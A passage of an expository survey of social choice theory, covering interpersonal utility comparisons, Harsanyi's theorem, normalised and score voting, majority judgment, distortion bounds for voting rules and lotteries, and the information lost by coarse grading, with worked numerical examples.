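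| Assumption | Changes that must not affect the result | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Any increasing transformation, chosen separately for each voter | Dictatorship |
| Separate cardinal scales | A new zero and a new unit, chosen separately for each voter | Dictatorship |
| Comparable levels | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Leximin; judging each option by its median utility |
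| Comparable units | A new zero for each voter, and a new unit shared by everyone | The utilitarian sum |
| Full comparability | A new zero and a new unit, both shared by everyone | The sum, leximin, and compromises such as adding the mean utility to the lowest |

*Leximin* ranks options by the utility of the worst-off voter. If two options tie, it compares the second worst-off voter under each, and so on. In the keen majority, the worst-off voters have 0.1 under B and 0 under A or C, so leximin elects B while the sum elects A.

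Two changes to the numbers show that leximin depends on comparable levels and the sum on comparable units. If we add 1 to all the utilities of the 40 voters, every option's sum rises by 40, so A still has the largest. But every voter now has a utility of 1 under A, while the worst-off voters under B still have 0.1, so leximin switches to A. If we instead replace every 0.1 in the original numbers with 0.5, all the utilities stay in the same order, both within and between voters, so leximin still elects B. But the sum switches to B, by 70 to 60.

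If units are comparable across people but zeros are not, the sum is the only rule that meets Arrow's conditions, treats voters alike and ranks one option above another whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If levels are comparable, several rules meet the same requirements. Leximin is the only one that also ensures that voters who are indifferent between two options do not affect how those options are ranked, and that the worse-off person wins in at least one conflict between two people.

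If everyone values a fixed baseline, such as the breakdown of negotiations, at 0 and prefers every option to it, the group can multiply utilities instead of adding them. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every option, so the order stays the same and nobody has to compare units across people. John Nash proposed this rule for bargaining in 1950. It works because, when comparing two options, the group can measure everyone's gains from a third outcome, the baseline.

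### Harsanyi's route to the weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi derived a sum of utilities without first assuming that utilities are comparable across people. His theorem assumes that the voters and the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for ranking lotteries, and that the group respects unanimous preferences, including indifference when every voter is indifferent. The group must then rank options by a weighted sum of the voters' lottery utilities.

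In outline, the proof first shows that the group's utility depends only on the voters' utilities, since the group is indifferent whenever every voter is. A coin toss between A and B gives each voter the average of their utilities for A and B, and it must give the group the average of its utilities for A and B. The function from the voters' utilities to the group's therefore turns averages into averages, and any such function is a weighted sum plus a constant.

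As Peitler and Schlag note, Harsanyi's theorem does not identify the weights. If each of the 60 voters in the keen majority has a weight of 1, B wins whenever each of the 40 has a weight above 1.35. Giving the 40 a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling their utilities, so choosing weights raises the same problem as comparing utilities across people. Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict Sen's, because it applies to one set of preferences at a time and puts no condition on how the weights change when preferences do.

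Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined someone choosing between societies who would have an equal chance of becoming each member of the chosen one. A rational person would maximize the members' average utility. But to calculate this average, the person must judge what it would be like to be each member, with that member's tastes, so the argument already relies on comparisons between people.

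Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that even with equal weights, Harsanyi's theorem does not establish utilitarianism, because a lottery utility need not measure wellbeing. Suppose wellbeing has a meaningful scale, and two cautious people each rank lotteries by the average square root of their own wellbeing. One policy gives both people 25 units, and another gives one of them 64 and the other nothing. A utilitarian who adds wellbeing prefers the second policy, by 64 to 50. Harsanyi's formula adds the square roots, so the first policy scores higher, by 10 to 8. A defender of Harsanyi has to argue that lottery utility is the right measure of wellbeing, which Hosoya tried to prove.

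Others doubt that a group should rank lotteries in this way. Suppose two patients need the same treatment and there is only enough for one. If it is equally good to treat either patient, the independence condition for lotteries implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking one of them, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

### Normalisation

A common way to avoid comparing people is to give everyone's scale the same size. *Relative utilitarianism* sets each voter's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then adds the utilities. Another method scales each voter's utilities to add up to 1. The two methods can produce different winners. Suppose 60 voters have utilities of 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, and the other 40 have 1 for B, 0.9 for C and 0 for A. With equal ranges, B beats A by 64 to 60. With equal sums, A beats B by 42.9 to 38.2, mainly because the 40 each divide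 their one unit almost equally between B and C.

Giving every voter's scores the same range treats the step from worst option to best as equally important to everyone. This is a defensible way to give voters equal influence, but it estimates wellbeing poorly when some people have much more at stake than others. When only two options are available, every voter scores one 1 and the other 0, so relative utilitarianism becomes majority voting and ignores how strongly each voter prefers their choice.

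Peitler and Schlag discuss an example of Pearce's in which equal ranges lead to a very bad result. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under X and 1,000 each under Y. A fifth child has a fatal illness and is cured under Y but dies under X. If every child's scale has the same range over these two options, X wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag then add four options, in each of which one of the other children dies. Nobody can choose these options, but Y wins if the scales cover them. The extra toy is then a tiny fraction of each of the four children's ranges, while the fifth child's death is a very large fraction of that child's range.

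Anyone who normalises utilities has to choose between two scales. One covers only the available options, so withdrawing an option can change the order of the others, as happened when C left the election with the mild majority and A overtook B. The other covers every conceivable option, so the result depends on how people feel about options nobody can choose. Suppose the 60 voters in the keen majority think an unavailable option D is as far below C as C is below A, and the 40 think D is exactly as bad as A. The utilities of the 60 become 1 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. B now beats A by 73 to 60, whereas A won by 60 to 46 when the scale left out D.

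Peitler and Schlag derive both versions from weakened forms of Arrow's requirements. In each version, an option can affect the order of the others only if it extends at least one person's range. This dependence is much narrower than the Borda count's. Adding a near-copy of A changed the Borda winner, but it would hardly change anyone's range, and so would hardly affect the normalised sums. The harder problem is deciding which options count as conceivable. Writing about a related method, Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner free to handpick the relevant set could justify "nearly any decision".

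### Does score voting escape Arrow's theorem?

*Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, from a website that campaigns for score voting, argues that the method does what Arrow supposedly proved impossible. Score voting has no dictator. If every voter rates A above B, A gets the higher total. A voter's rating of C does not enter the totals for A and B.

The third claim depends on the wording of independence, as the site concedes. Arrow's version lets the group's order of A and B depend only on how each voter orders them. Score voting fails this version because each of the 100 voters orders A and B the same way in the mild-majority and keen-majority cases, yet the winner differs. It satisfies a version that lets the result depend on the voters' ratings of A and B. The campaigners are therefore right that Arrow's theorem does not cover score voting. Score voting avoids the theorem because it treats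 one voter's step from 3 to 4 as worth the same as any other voter's. This is easy to defend as a way of giving every voter equal influence, but if the totals are supposed to measure utilitarian welfare, it is an assumption about people that the ballots cannot confirm.

Independence can also fail in practice if voters adjust their ratings when the list of options changes, as they did when C withdrew from the election with the mild majority. In that election, A overtakes B once 38 of the 60 majority voters stretch their ratings to fill the scale. Voters who always use the whole scale are normalising their ratings over the available options. If every voter does this and otherwise rates honestly, score voting becomes relative utilitarianism, and its result depends in the same way on which options are on the ballot.

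### Can words provide a common scale?

Grades avoid Arrow's theorem without requiring cardinal utilities. Arrow wanted to exclude cardinal information, but by allowing only rankings he also excluded grades, which carry more ordinal information than a ranking. Ranking options by their median grades meets all five of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, which lets the order of two options depend on the grades those two receive. If voters share grading standards, the grades are a case of comparable levels.

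Balinski and Laraki's majority judgment refines this rule, and they insist that voters must share a "common language" of grades. To see why, suppose that on a panel of three judges, Judge 2 feels exactly as Judge 1 does about both options but grades more strictly.

| Option | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Poor | Terrible | Poor |
| B | Fair | Terrible | Excellent | Fair |

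B wins. If Judge 2 used Judge 1's standards and graded A Good and B Fair, the medians would be Good for A and Fair for B, and A would win. The judges' rankings and feelings are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on how strictly Judge 2 grades.

Michael Morreau proved a theorem about this worry in 2016. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, then grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again. This is because a judge's "Poor" could mean anything if we know nothing about that judge's standards. Only the order of the judge's grades remains meaningful, which is the assumption in the first row of the table of comparisons.

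Balinski and Laraki answer that words such as Excellent and Poor have shared meanings, so thresholds do not vary without limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they never define "common language" precisely. One way to define it is to limit how far standards may differ. If no voter's grade is more than one step from what a common standard would give, then no option's median can be more than one step off. Two options whose medians would be at least three steps apart under the common standard must then stay in the right order, but options that are closer together may not. Morreau's theorem is therefore no reason to abandon grades, but in a close contest the leading options could easily share a median, so even small differences in strictness could decide the winner.

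Late in life, Arrow spoke favourably of this kind of ballot. In *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, recorded in 2012 by The Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, he described voters sorting options into three or four classes, such as very good, good and bad. He said this possibility was "not included in my theorem" and "changes the nature of voting". According to the range-voting campaigners, he also thought that score voting with three or four levels was probably the best system for electing a single winner. He said such ballots do not necessarily avoid paradoxes but seem to make them less important in practice.

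Arrow made these remarks in conversation. He defended adding up approvals by saying that if "I approve and you approve, we sort of should count equally". This principle treats voters as equals, and it can hold even if one of them cares far more than the other. Arrow did not claim that people's utilities could be measured, and he did not retract his theorem, which is about rankings.

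## How much welfare can be lost when only rankings are known

Arrow's theorem shows that any rule based on rankings must break at least one appealing condition, but not how much harm this does. Suppose people's utilities are comparable and the aim is to maximize their sum. A rule that uses only rankings may then fall short of the maximum, and the usual measure of this shortfall is distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006.

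### Measuring the loss

As with noisy comparisons, distortion is a worst-case ratio. Here the worst case covers all possible rankings and all utilities that fit them:

distortion = worst case of (welfare of the best option) / (welfare of the winner)

A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best option. A distortion of 3 means the winner may have only a third of the best option's welfare.

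In the election where 60 voters rank A over B over C and 40 rank B over C over A, electing A gives a ratio of 94/60, or 1.57, if the majority only mildly prefers A to B. Electing B gives 60/46, or 1.30, if the majority strongly prefers A. Both ratios can be higher, even if every voter values their best option at 1 and their worst at 0. If A wins, at worst the 60 like B just as much as A, which gives 100/60, or 1.67. If B wins, at worst the 60 like B no more than C, which gives 60/40, or 1.5. On this assumption B is the safer choice, although a majority prefers A.

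*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) begins with an even simpler case. Fifty voters prefer A to B, fifty prefer B to A, and each voter's two utilities add up to 1. Suppose the rule elects A. A's supporters may be almost indifferent, valuing each option at about 0.5, while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. Total welfare is then about 25 under A and 75 under B, so the loss is a factor of about 3. The same loss is possible if the rule elects B, because the rankings are symmetric. Tossing a coin gives an average welfare of 50 and reduces the factor to about 1.5. The possible loss is also smaller when the winner has a clear majority. If a share p of the voters prefer the winner, the factor is at most 2/p − 1, which is 2.33 for a 60% majority and 1.22 for a 90% one.

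Without some limit on utilities, any rule that names a single winner could lose almost all the possible welfare, because one voter could care a million times more than everyone else. Picking one of m options at random would secure at least 1/m of the best option's welfare on average, and Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues note in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2024) that no rule can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Researchers therefore usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

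### Plurality and the factor of m squared

Under that assumption, plurality has a distortion of at most m². The proof takes four steps, with n voters and m options:

1. The n first places are shared among m options, so the plurality winner has at least n/m of them.
2. A voter's utilities add up to 1, so the voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m to them.
3. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m × 1/m, or n/m².
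4. No voter values any option at more than 1, so no option has a welfare above n.

Dividing n by n/m² gives m². With 11 options the limit is 121.

That is a poor guarantee, but no other rule that names a single winner can improve on its order of magnitude. Suppose there are 100 voters and 11 options. Ten options are each the favourite of ten voters, and all 100 voters rank the eleventh, K, second. If the rule elects K, the ratio has no limit, because the voters may care only about their favourites, which leaves K with a welfare of 0. If the rule elects one of the favourites, its ten supporters may value all 11 options equally, which gives the winner a welfare of 10/11, or 0.91. The other 90 voters may value their favourite and K at 0.5 each, which brings K's welfare to 45.9 and the ratio to 50.5. With m options, the same construction gives a ratio of m(m − 2)/2 + 1, which also grows with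 the square of m.

The Borda count always elects K here. K gets 9 points from every voter, for a total of 900, and no other option can get more than 820. The Borda count therefore has unbounded distortion, as Procaccia and Rosenschein showed. K is also the Condorcet winner, beating every other option by 90 to 10, so every rule that elects Condorcet winners also has unbounded distortion.

### What a lottery can guarantee

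A rule that chooses at random can reduce the worst-case loss. In the earlier example with groups of 60 and 40 voters, suppose each voter's utilities add up to 1. If A wins, the worst case is that the 60 value all three options equally and the 40 care only about B, so B has a total utility of 60 and A has 20, a factor of 3. If B wins, the worst case is that the 60 care only about A and the 40 value all three equally, so A has 73.3 and B has 13.3, a factor of 5.5. A lottery that elects A with a probability of 55% and B with 45% never loses more than a factor of 1.58 in expected welfare.

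When the number of options, m, is large, the best possible guarantee for a lottery limits the welfare loss to a factor of order √m. An example with 100 voters and 100 options shows why the guarantee can't be much better. Ten options are each the favourite of ten voters, so any lottery gives at least one of these ten a probability of 10% or less. Suppose that option's supporters value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90 voters value every option at 0.01. Its total welfare is then 10.9, and every other option's is 0.9. The lottery's average welfare is at most 0.1 × 10.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.9, so the loss is a factor of at least 5.7.

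Ebadian and colleagues found the first rule that reaches order √m. It uses a *stable lottery*, an idea from the election of committees. Suppose ten options are drawn independently from a probability distribution, an opponent chooses an eleventh, and a random voter picks a favourite among the eleven. If the opponent also drew from the distribution, each option would have a 1 in 11 chance of being picked. In a stable lottery, no choice by the opponent has more than a 1 in 11 chance. A game-theoretic argument shows that such a distribution always exists.

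On average, at most one voter in 11 prefers the best of the 100 options to all ten options drawn, and these voters contribute at most n/11 to its welfare. Every other voter likes at least one of the ten as much as the best option, so these voters contribute at most the combined welfare of the ten. The best option's welfare is therefore at most n/11 plus ten times the average welfare of one draw from the stable lottery. A completely random option has an average welfare of n/100, and ten times that is n/10, which is more than n/11. So if a coin toss decides between a draw from the stable lottery and a completely random option, the loss is at most a factor of 20, or 2√m. A rule that names a single winner from 100 options could lose a factor of about 4,900.

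### When preferences come from distances

Much smaller losses are possible if preferences have a spatial structure. Suppose voters and options are points in a space, such as homes and possible sites for a library, or positions on political issues. Each voter ranks nearer options higher, and the best option has the smallest total distance to the voters. The rule uses only the rankings, not the positions. Distortion is now the worst-case ratio of the winner's total distance to the best option's total distance.

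When voters split evenly between two options, their total distance to the winner can again be 3 times their total distance to the other option. Suppose A wins, its 50 supporters stand halfway between A and B, 1 km from each, and B's 50 supporters stand at B. The total distance is 50 + 100 = 150 km to A and 50 km to B. If B wins instead, swapping the names in this example gives the same factor of 3. In the original example, choosing by coin toss gives an average total of 100 km, twice the total for B.

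The triangle inequality, which makes a detour at least as long as the direct route, limits the loss when a majority prefers the winner. Anyone who prefers A to B is at least as close to A as to B, so the distance between A and B is at most twice that voter's distance to B. The other voters are farther from A than from B by at most the distance between A and B. If a share p of voters prefer A, these bounds together imply that the total distance to A is at most 2/p − 1 times the total distance to B. This is the same formula as for two options with utilities that add up to 1. A Condorcet winner therefore has a distortion of at most 3.

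Cycles are harder because every option loses to some other option. In 2015 Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues showed that the Copeland rule has a distortion of 5, and conjectured that 3 was possible. Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang found a rule with a distortion of 4.236 in 2019. In 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved the conjecture with a rule called *plurality matching*.

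The rule looks for an option W that allows every voter to be paired with a partner, with each voter used as a partner exactly once, so that each voter likes W at least as much as the partner's favourite. Such an option always exists. The pairing bounds W's cost as follows, where O is the best option:

- The voter is at least as close to W as to the partner's favourite.
- Going from the voter to O and on to the partner's favourite is at least as long as going there directly.
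- The distance from O to the partner's favourite is at most twice the partner's distance to O, because the partner is at least as close to the favourite as to O.

A voter's distance to W is therefore at most their own distance to O plus twice their partner's distance to O. Each voter is the partner of exactly one voter, so the total distance from voters to W is at most three times the total distance to O.

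In the election with 60 and 40 voters, A passes this test. The 40 voters who rank A last need partners whose favourite is A, and there are 60 of those. The other 60 can be paired with anyone. B fails because the 60 voters who prefer A to B would all need partners whose favourite is B, and there are only 40. A simpler rule, *plurality veto*, also has a distortion of 3. Each option starts with a point for every first place. The voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite option that still has points, and the last option to run out of points wins.

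Familiar rules do worse. Anshelevich and colleagues report that the distortion of instant-runoff voting and of every positional scoring rule grows at least as fast as the square root of log m. For instant-runoff voting, it is at most of order log m. Rules also do worse when options arrive one at a time, as when a committee interviews applicants and cannot return to someone it has rejected. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below √13, or about 3.6, in this setting.

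### The search for the best lottery

With distances, electing a random voter's favourite has a distortion just below 3, which approaches 3 as the electorate grows. The coin-toss example shows that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below 2, and Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan raised this lower limit to 2.1126 in 2022. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) then introduced the first rule whose distortion stays clearly below 3, at 2.753. The rule combines maximal lotteries, which do worst when nearly half the voters are close to the best option, with a second rule that does well in those cases.

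Progress was much faster in 2026. Fabian Frank and Qilin Ye independently reached 2.5, and Shah reached 2.1441 in *Draw, Then Draw* (2026). *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the best result so far, 2.1248, with a rule that draws the winner from a generalized stable lottery. An earlier version gave 2.13713, which Ghasemi and colleagues still list. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of the analysis to the OpenAI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and checked part of the final proof by computer.

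These results also show how useful each kind of ordinal information is. The first row of the table comes from *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026).

| What the rule knows | Smallest distortion a lottery can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Which option wins each majority comparison | 4 |
| How many voters prefer each option in every pair | 3 |
| How many voters give each ranking of every three options | 2.33 |
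| Every voter's full ranking | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Most of the benefit of full rankings is therefore available from comparisons of three options at a time.

A lottery over many options can give some probability to options that most voters find unacceptable, and it is hard to explain to the public. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proves that in every election, some lottery between two options has a distortion below 3. The guaranteed improvement is tiny in general but substantial if one option is popular. If half the voters rank the same option first, some two-option lottery has a distortion of at most 2.33. No two-option lottery can guarantee less than 2.33 in every election.

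### Do worst cases mislead?

If each voter's utilities add up to 1, plurality seems better by these results than the Borda count and every rule that elects Condorcet winners. Few theorists would accept that conclusion. The example with K shows how it arises. The best option's welfare is only 10 among 100 voters, but K's ratio is infinite because its welfare is 0, and it would be infinite even if the loss were smaller.

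The results also depend heavily on what we assume about utilities. For the election with 60 and 40 voters, the worst-case factors are:

| Assumption | If A wins | If B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter's best option is worth 1 and worst 0 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Costs are distances | 2.33 | 4 |

B is the safer choice in the first row and A in the other two. Neither normalisation measures how much people care, and the distance assumption can fail too. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah point out in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) that people may prefer a more distant library because it is on their way to work, and voters may distrust a candidate whose positions they share. Cai and colleagues reply that the aim is not to model reality exactly, and that a rule that does tolerably well for every arrangement of points is unlikely to behave unreasonably.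 This is a fair defense of the rules that pass the test, but it gives little reason to reject a rule that fails only in strange cases.

### Averages instead of worst cases

In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) replace the worst case over utilities with an average. They take the rankings as given and draw the utilities behind them independently from one distribution, much as Pivato does. *Expected distortion* is the average ratio of the winner's welfare to the best option's, so here a higher number is better and 1 is perfect. A rule must still do well for every set of rankings, including unlikely ones.

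With two options, simple majority is best whatever the distribution. With more, the positional scoring rule that gives each place its expected utility as points is nearly the best in large electorates, provided the distribution stays fixed as the electorate grows. That rule requires knowing the distribution, so Gonczarowski and colleagues designed *binomial voting*, which doesn't. It gives place k points proportional to the chance of getting at least k heads when a fair coin is tossed once for each option. For three options the chances are 7/8, 4/8 and 1/8. These are equally spaced, so the rule is the Borda count and elects B. For seven options the points, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, are 1, 0.94, 0.78, 0.5, 0.22, 0.06 and 0. The largest steps are in the middle, whereas the best points for a bell curve have their largest steps at the ends.

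Each coin toss corresponds to a utility being above or below the distribution's median. A voter's k-th choice is worth more than the median exactly when at least k of the voter's utilities are above it. An option's total points are therefore the expected number of voters who value it above the median. Averaged over all the options, this number is half of the n voters, so the winner has at least n/2 points. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the winner's expected welfare is at least n/2 times the median, and no option's welfare can exceed n. With a median of 0.5, binomial voting guarantees at least a quarter of the highest expected welfare that any rule could achieve. With a median of 0.02, it guarantees only 1%. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no single rule can guarantee a fixed share for every distribution.

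*Beyond the worst case* (2023) shows that even if utilities are independent draws, every voting rule can have high distortion on average. Suppose each of 100 voters values each of ten options at 1 with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and otherwise at 0. Typically only one or two voters value any option at all and the rest order the options arbitrarily, so the rankings hardly help to find an option that someone values. When utilities are only 0 or 1, asking each voter for a single rating removes most of the loss. The Borda count did far better in the simulations by Boutilier and colleagues, which drew utilities from a uniform distribution, where such extreme differences between voters are rare.

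Independence is also unrealistic, as Gonczarowski and colleagues acknowledge. Some candidates are stronger than others, and an American voter whose favourite is a Republican will probably prefer another Republican to a Democrat. Expected distortion is a better guide than the worst case if the assumed distribution is roughly right, but the rankings alone are not enough to confirm that it is.

### Rules that do well on both assumptions

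Someone who doubts both the distance assumption and the normalisation can look for a rule that copes with either. The example with K shows why this is difficult. These are the worst-case factors for its two possible kinds of winner:

| Assumption | If K wins | If one of the ten favourites wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | No limit | 50.5 |
| Costs are distances | 1.22 | 19 |

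Under the distance assumption, K is nearly ideal because 90% of voters prefer it to any given rival. K also qualifies under plurality matching. The rules that do best under one assumption can therefore do badly under the other. Gkatzelis and colleagues found that plurality's distortion grows in proportion to m under the distance assumption. They also found that plurality veto's distortion is at least of order n/m when each voter's utilities add up to 1, so it grows with the number of voters.

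They then modified plurality veto so that its distortion stays below a constant with distances and is of order m² with utilities that add up to 1, the best orders of magnitude possible for a rule that names a single winner. A lottery called the truncated harmonic rule achieves constant distortion with distances and close to order √m with utilities that add up to 1. One can use these rules without knowing which assumption is true, but they require complete rankings. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that if voters list only a few top choices, no rule can match the best guarantees on both assumptions. The guarantee of order m² is also weak, so even a rule with the best guarantees on both assumptions can still lose a lot of welfare.

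### What one mark of intensity adds

Adding a little information to the ballot can reduce welfare loss more than using a better voting rule. In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah let voters mark the steps in their ranking where utility drops steeply. With a threshold of one half, voters mark the step from A to B if B is worth at most half as much to them as A.

Suppose the 60 voters must mark every steep step, and value their best option at 1 and their worst at 0. If they leave the step from A to B unmarked, each of them values B at more than 0.5. B's total is then above 70, against 60 for A, so B is best. If they mark the step, B's total is at most 70, so electing A loses at most a factor of 1.17. From the rankings alone, no single winner could guarantee a factor below 1.5.

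The result depends on the marks being compulsory. If they are voluntary, an unmarked step gives no information, and in the worst case nobody marks anything. But ignoring the marks voters do make can lose much welfare. Suppose each voter's utilities add up to 1 and one group of voters marks every step. Then each voter in that group values their favourite at 0.5 or more. Kahng and colleagues construct elections in which a rule that uses this fact loses at most a factor of 4, however many options there are. A rule that uses only the rankings can lose a factor of √m/2, even if it uses a lottery.

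Compulsory marks cannot improve the order of √m for lotteries at any threshold. For rules that name a single winner, they might reduce m² to about m^1.25 with the right threshold, but Kahng and colleagues have not found a rule that does so. Knowing that every voter has a clear favourite helps much more. With 11 options, their bound for plurality is 66 in general, but 3.8 if every voter values their second choice at most a tenth as much as their first. Plurality then does well without any marks, because first choices contain most of the information about welfare.

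*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studied the same marks with distances. A voter marks the step between two consecutive options if the nearer one is at most a fraction α as far away as the next. Voluntary marks again leave the distortion at 3. With compulsory marks, no rule that names a single winner can guarantee a distortion below the larger of two limits, 1 + 2α and one that falls as α rises. The smallest value of this larger limit is 1.83 for two options, at α = 0.41, and about 2.4 for ten, and it approaches 3 as the number of options grows. The paper also gives a rule that does better than 3 when voters' first marks come early in their rankings. If α is 1/3 and every voter's first mark comes directly after their second choice, the rule's distortion is at most 2.33.

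### What distortion takes for granted

All these figures assume that voters rank the options honestly, that their utilities are comparable and that the group wants the largest total utility. Calculating distortion tests none of these assumptions. In the keen majority example, electing A gives a ratio of 1, the best possible, even though the 40 voters get nothing. If each of the 40 has twice as much at stake as each of the 60, electing A instead of B reduces total utility by a factor of 1.43. Assuming that each voter's utilities add up to 1 excludes this case from the calculation but doesn't show that it never happens.

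Ebadian and colleagues also measured distortion for the n-th root of the product of the voters' utilities, which favours outcomes that leave nobody with very little. They found a lottery with a distortion of order log m and proved that no rule can achieve a lower order. Like Nash's bargaining rule, which also multiplies utilities, this measure needs no common unit but does need a meaningful zero for each voter.

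## What is lost when ratings are sorted into a few grades

Rankings keep the order of every pair of options, but coarse grades can lose it. A voter who grades two options Good may prefer one of them, and the ballot doesn't show which. This adds to any loss from ignoring strength of preference, and it affects cardinal ballots too, because every real scale has a limited number of steps.

### How much rounding removes

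When voters round their ratings to steps of width h, each exact rating lies within h/2 of the reported number. If every position in that range is equally likely, the average squared error is h²/12. Rounding to whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 10 therefore adds an error variance of about 0.08. If a voter's exact ratings have a standard deviation of 2, their variance is 4, and the error variance is about 2% of that.

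Sorting ratings into fewer grades loses more of their variation. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. Sorting them into k grades of equal width gives an error variance of 1/(12k²), so the grades keep 1 − 1/k² of the original variance and lose the variation among options that share a grade. They keep 75% with two grades, 89% with three and 96% with five. *Silence is golden, but my measures still see*, which deals with outcome measures in large trials, reports the same three figures.

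If utilities follow a bell curve, the best places to cut are less obvious. Cox (1957) asked how to group observations to retain as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for the bell curve. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, solved the same problem for engineers who convert signals into digital form. Max's solution represents every member of a group by the group's average and places each cut halfway between two neighbouring averages. With two groups, the cut is at the mean and the halves average 0.80 standard deviations above and below it, so the group averages have 0.80², or 64%, of the original variance.

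The table gives Max's results for the bell curve beside those for an even spread. Its last two columns show the chance that two randomly chosen options share a grade.

| Grades | Variance kept, even spread | Variance kept, bell curve | Chance of a tie, even spread | Chance of a tie, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 89% | 81% | 33% | 36% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 25% | 28% |
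| 5 | 96% | 92% | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 10% | 12% |

These figures assume that the cuts are in the best places. *Optimal binning of continuous traits* (Wu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a study of the scales that dairy breeders use to grade cattle, found that seven well-placed grades keep about 95% of the variance and nine keep about 97%. But three grades keep only 3% if the two cuts are three standard deviations on either side of the mean, because nearly every animal falls into the middle grade. Grade inflation has a similar effect, because a five-grade scale works like a two-grade scale if everybody uses only the top two grades.

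### What ties do to a choice

Suppose a voter picks between two options and tosses a coin when both have the same grade. With five equally common grades, the voter faces a tie 20% of the time and so picks the worse option 10% of the time. Each of these mistakes usually loses little, because options that share a grade are usually close in value. If there are k equally common grades and utilities are spread evenly, the probability of a tie is 1/k, and the average gap between tied options is 1/k of the average gap between any two options. Ties therefore lose 1/k² of what a perfect choice would gain over a random one, which is 25% with two grades and 4% with five.

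Ties for first place become more common as the number of options grows. With five equally common grades and four options, there is a 36% chance that at least two share the highest grade the voter gives. With ten options, the chance is 71%. A single judge therefore needs a finer scale for a long shortlist than for two finalists.

### When many voters make up for coarse grades

One voter's rounding error can cancel another's, but not when both errors are in the same direction. If all voters think one film deserves 3.6 stars and another deserves 4.4, and they all round to the nearest whole star, both films get 4 stars from everybody, however many people vote.

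Now suppose that some voters are stricter than others. Each voter's cut-offs, the points at which a film moves up a star, are shifted up or down from the usual ones by as much as half a star, with every shift equally likely. Then 60% of voters give the first film 4 stars and 40% give it 3, so it averages 3.6. The second likewise averages 4.4. The differences between voters have restored the exact averages, even though each voter still gives only whole stars.

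Approval voting works the same way with only two grades. In the election with 60 and 40 voters, B beats A if more than 20 of the 60 approve B as well as A. If voters' cut-offs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each candidate's number of approvals equals its total utility, so B wins when the 60 value it above one third. The mild majority values B at 0.9, so 54 of the 60 approve it and B wins by 94 to 60. The keen majority values B at 0.1, so six of the 60 approve it and A wins by 60 to 46.

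This match fails when all voters use the same cut-off. If all 100 voters approve only what they value above 0.5, the 60 who value B at 0.4 do not approve it. A then wins by 60 to 40, although B's total utility is 64 and A's is 60.

The designers of majority judgment want all voters to share one grading standard. A shared standard makes each grade easier to interpret, but it also gives voters the same rounding errors, which can't cancel out when the grades are averaged. If standards vary and different voters grade different options, however, an option can lose simply because its graders were strict.

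Small panels benefit much less from varied standards. Suppose everyone agrees that two options are worth 0.60 and 0.65. A voter who can only approve or reject will separate them only if that voter's cut-off falls between the two values. If cut-offs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of this is 5%. With ten voters, there is a 60% chance that nobody separates the options. With 100 voters, the chance is 0.6%. If the ten voters have five grades instead of two, each has four cut-offs, and if these are independent, the chance falls from 60% to 13%.

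### Long lists and unknown cut-offs

Ranking many options in this way takes a very large number of voters. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) calculated how many in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, using a model in which all voters agree on the order of the options and answer without error. Each voter can only approve or reject, and nobody else knows that voter's cut-off.

The first voter splits the options into two groups, and each later voter can split at most one of the existing groups. Most later voters add nothing, because their cut-offs fall between the same two options as an earlier voter's. A website collecting the ratings could invite only the voters it needed if it knew their cut-offs. Since it doesn't, it has to question voters before it can tell whether their ratings add anything.

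Villemaud and colleagues prove that the expected number of voters needed for a complete ranking is infinite, because two options may be arbitrarily close together. A nearly perfect ranking of n options takes a number of voters proportional to n². By their formula, with 10,000 voters and 100 options, about one neighbouring pair would still be in doubt on average. Sorting the 100 options by direct comparison takes fewer than 700 well-chosen questions.

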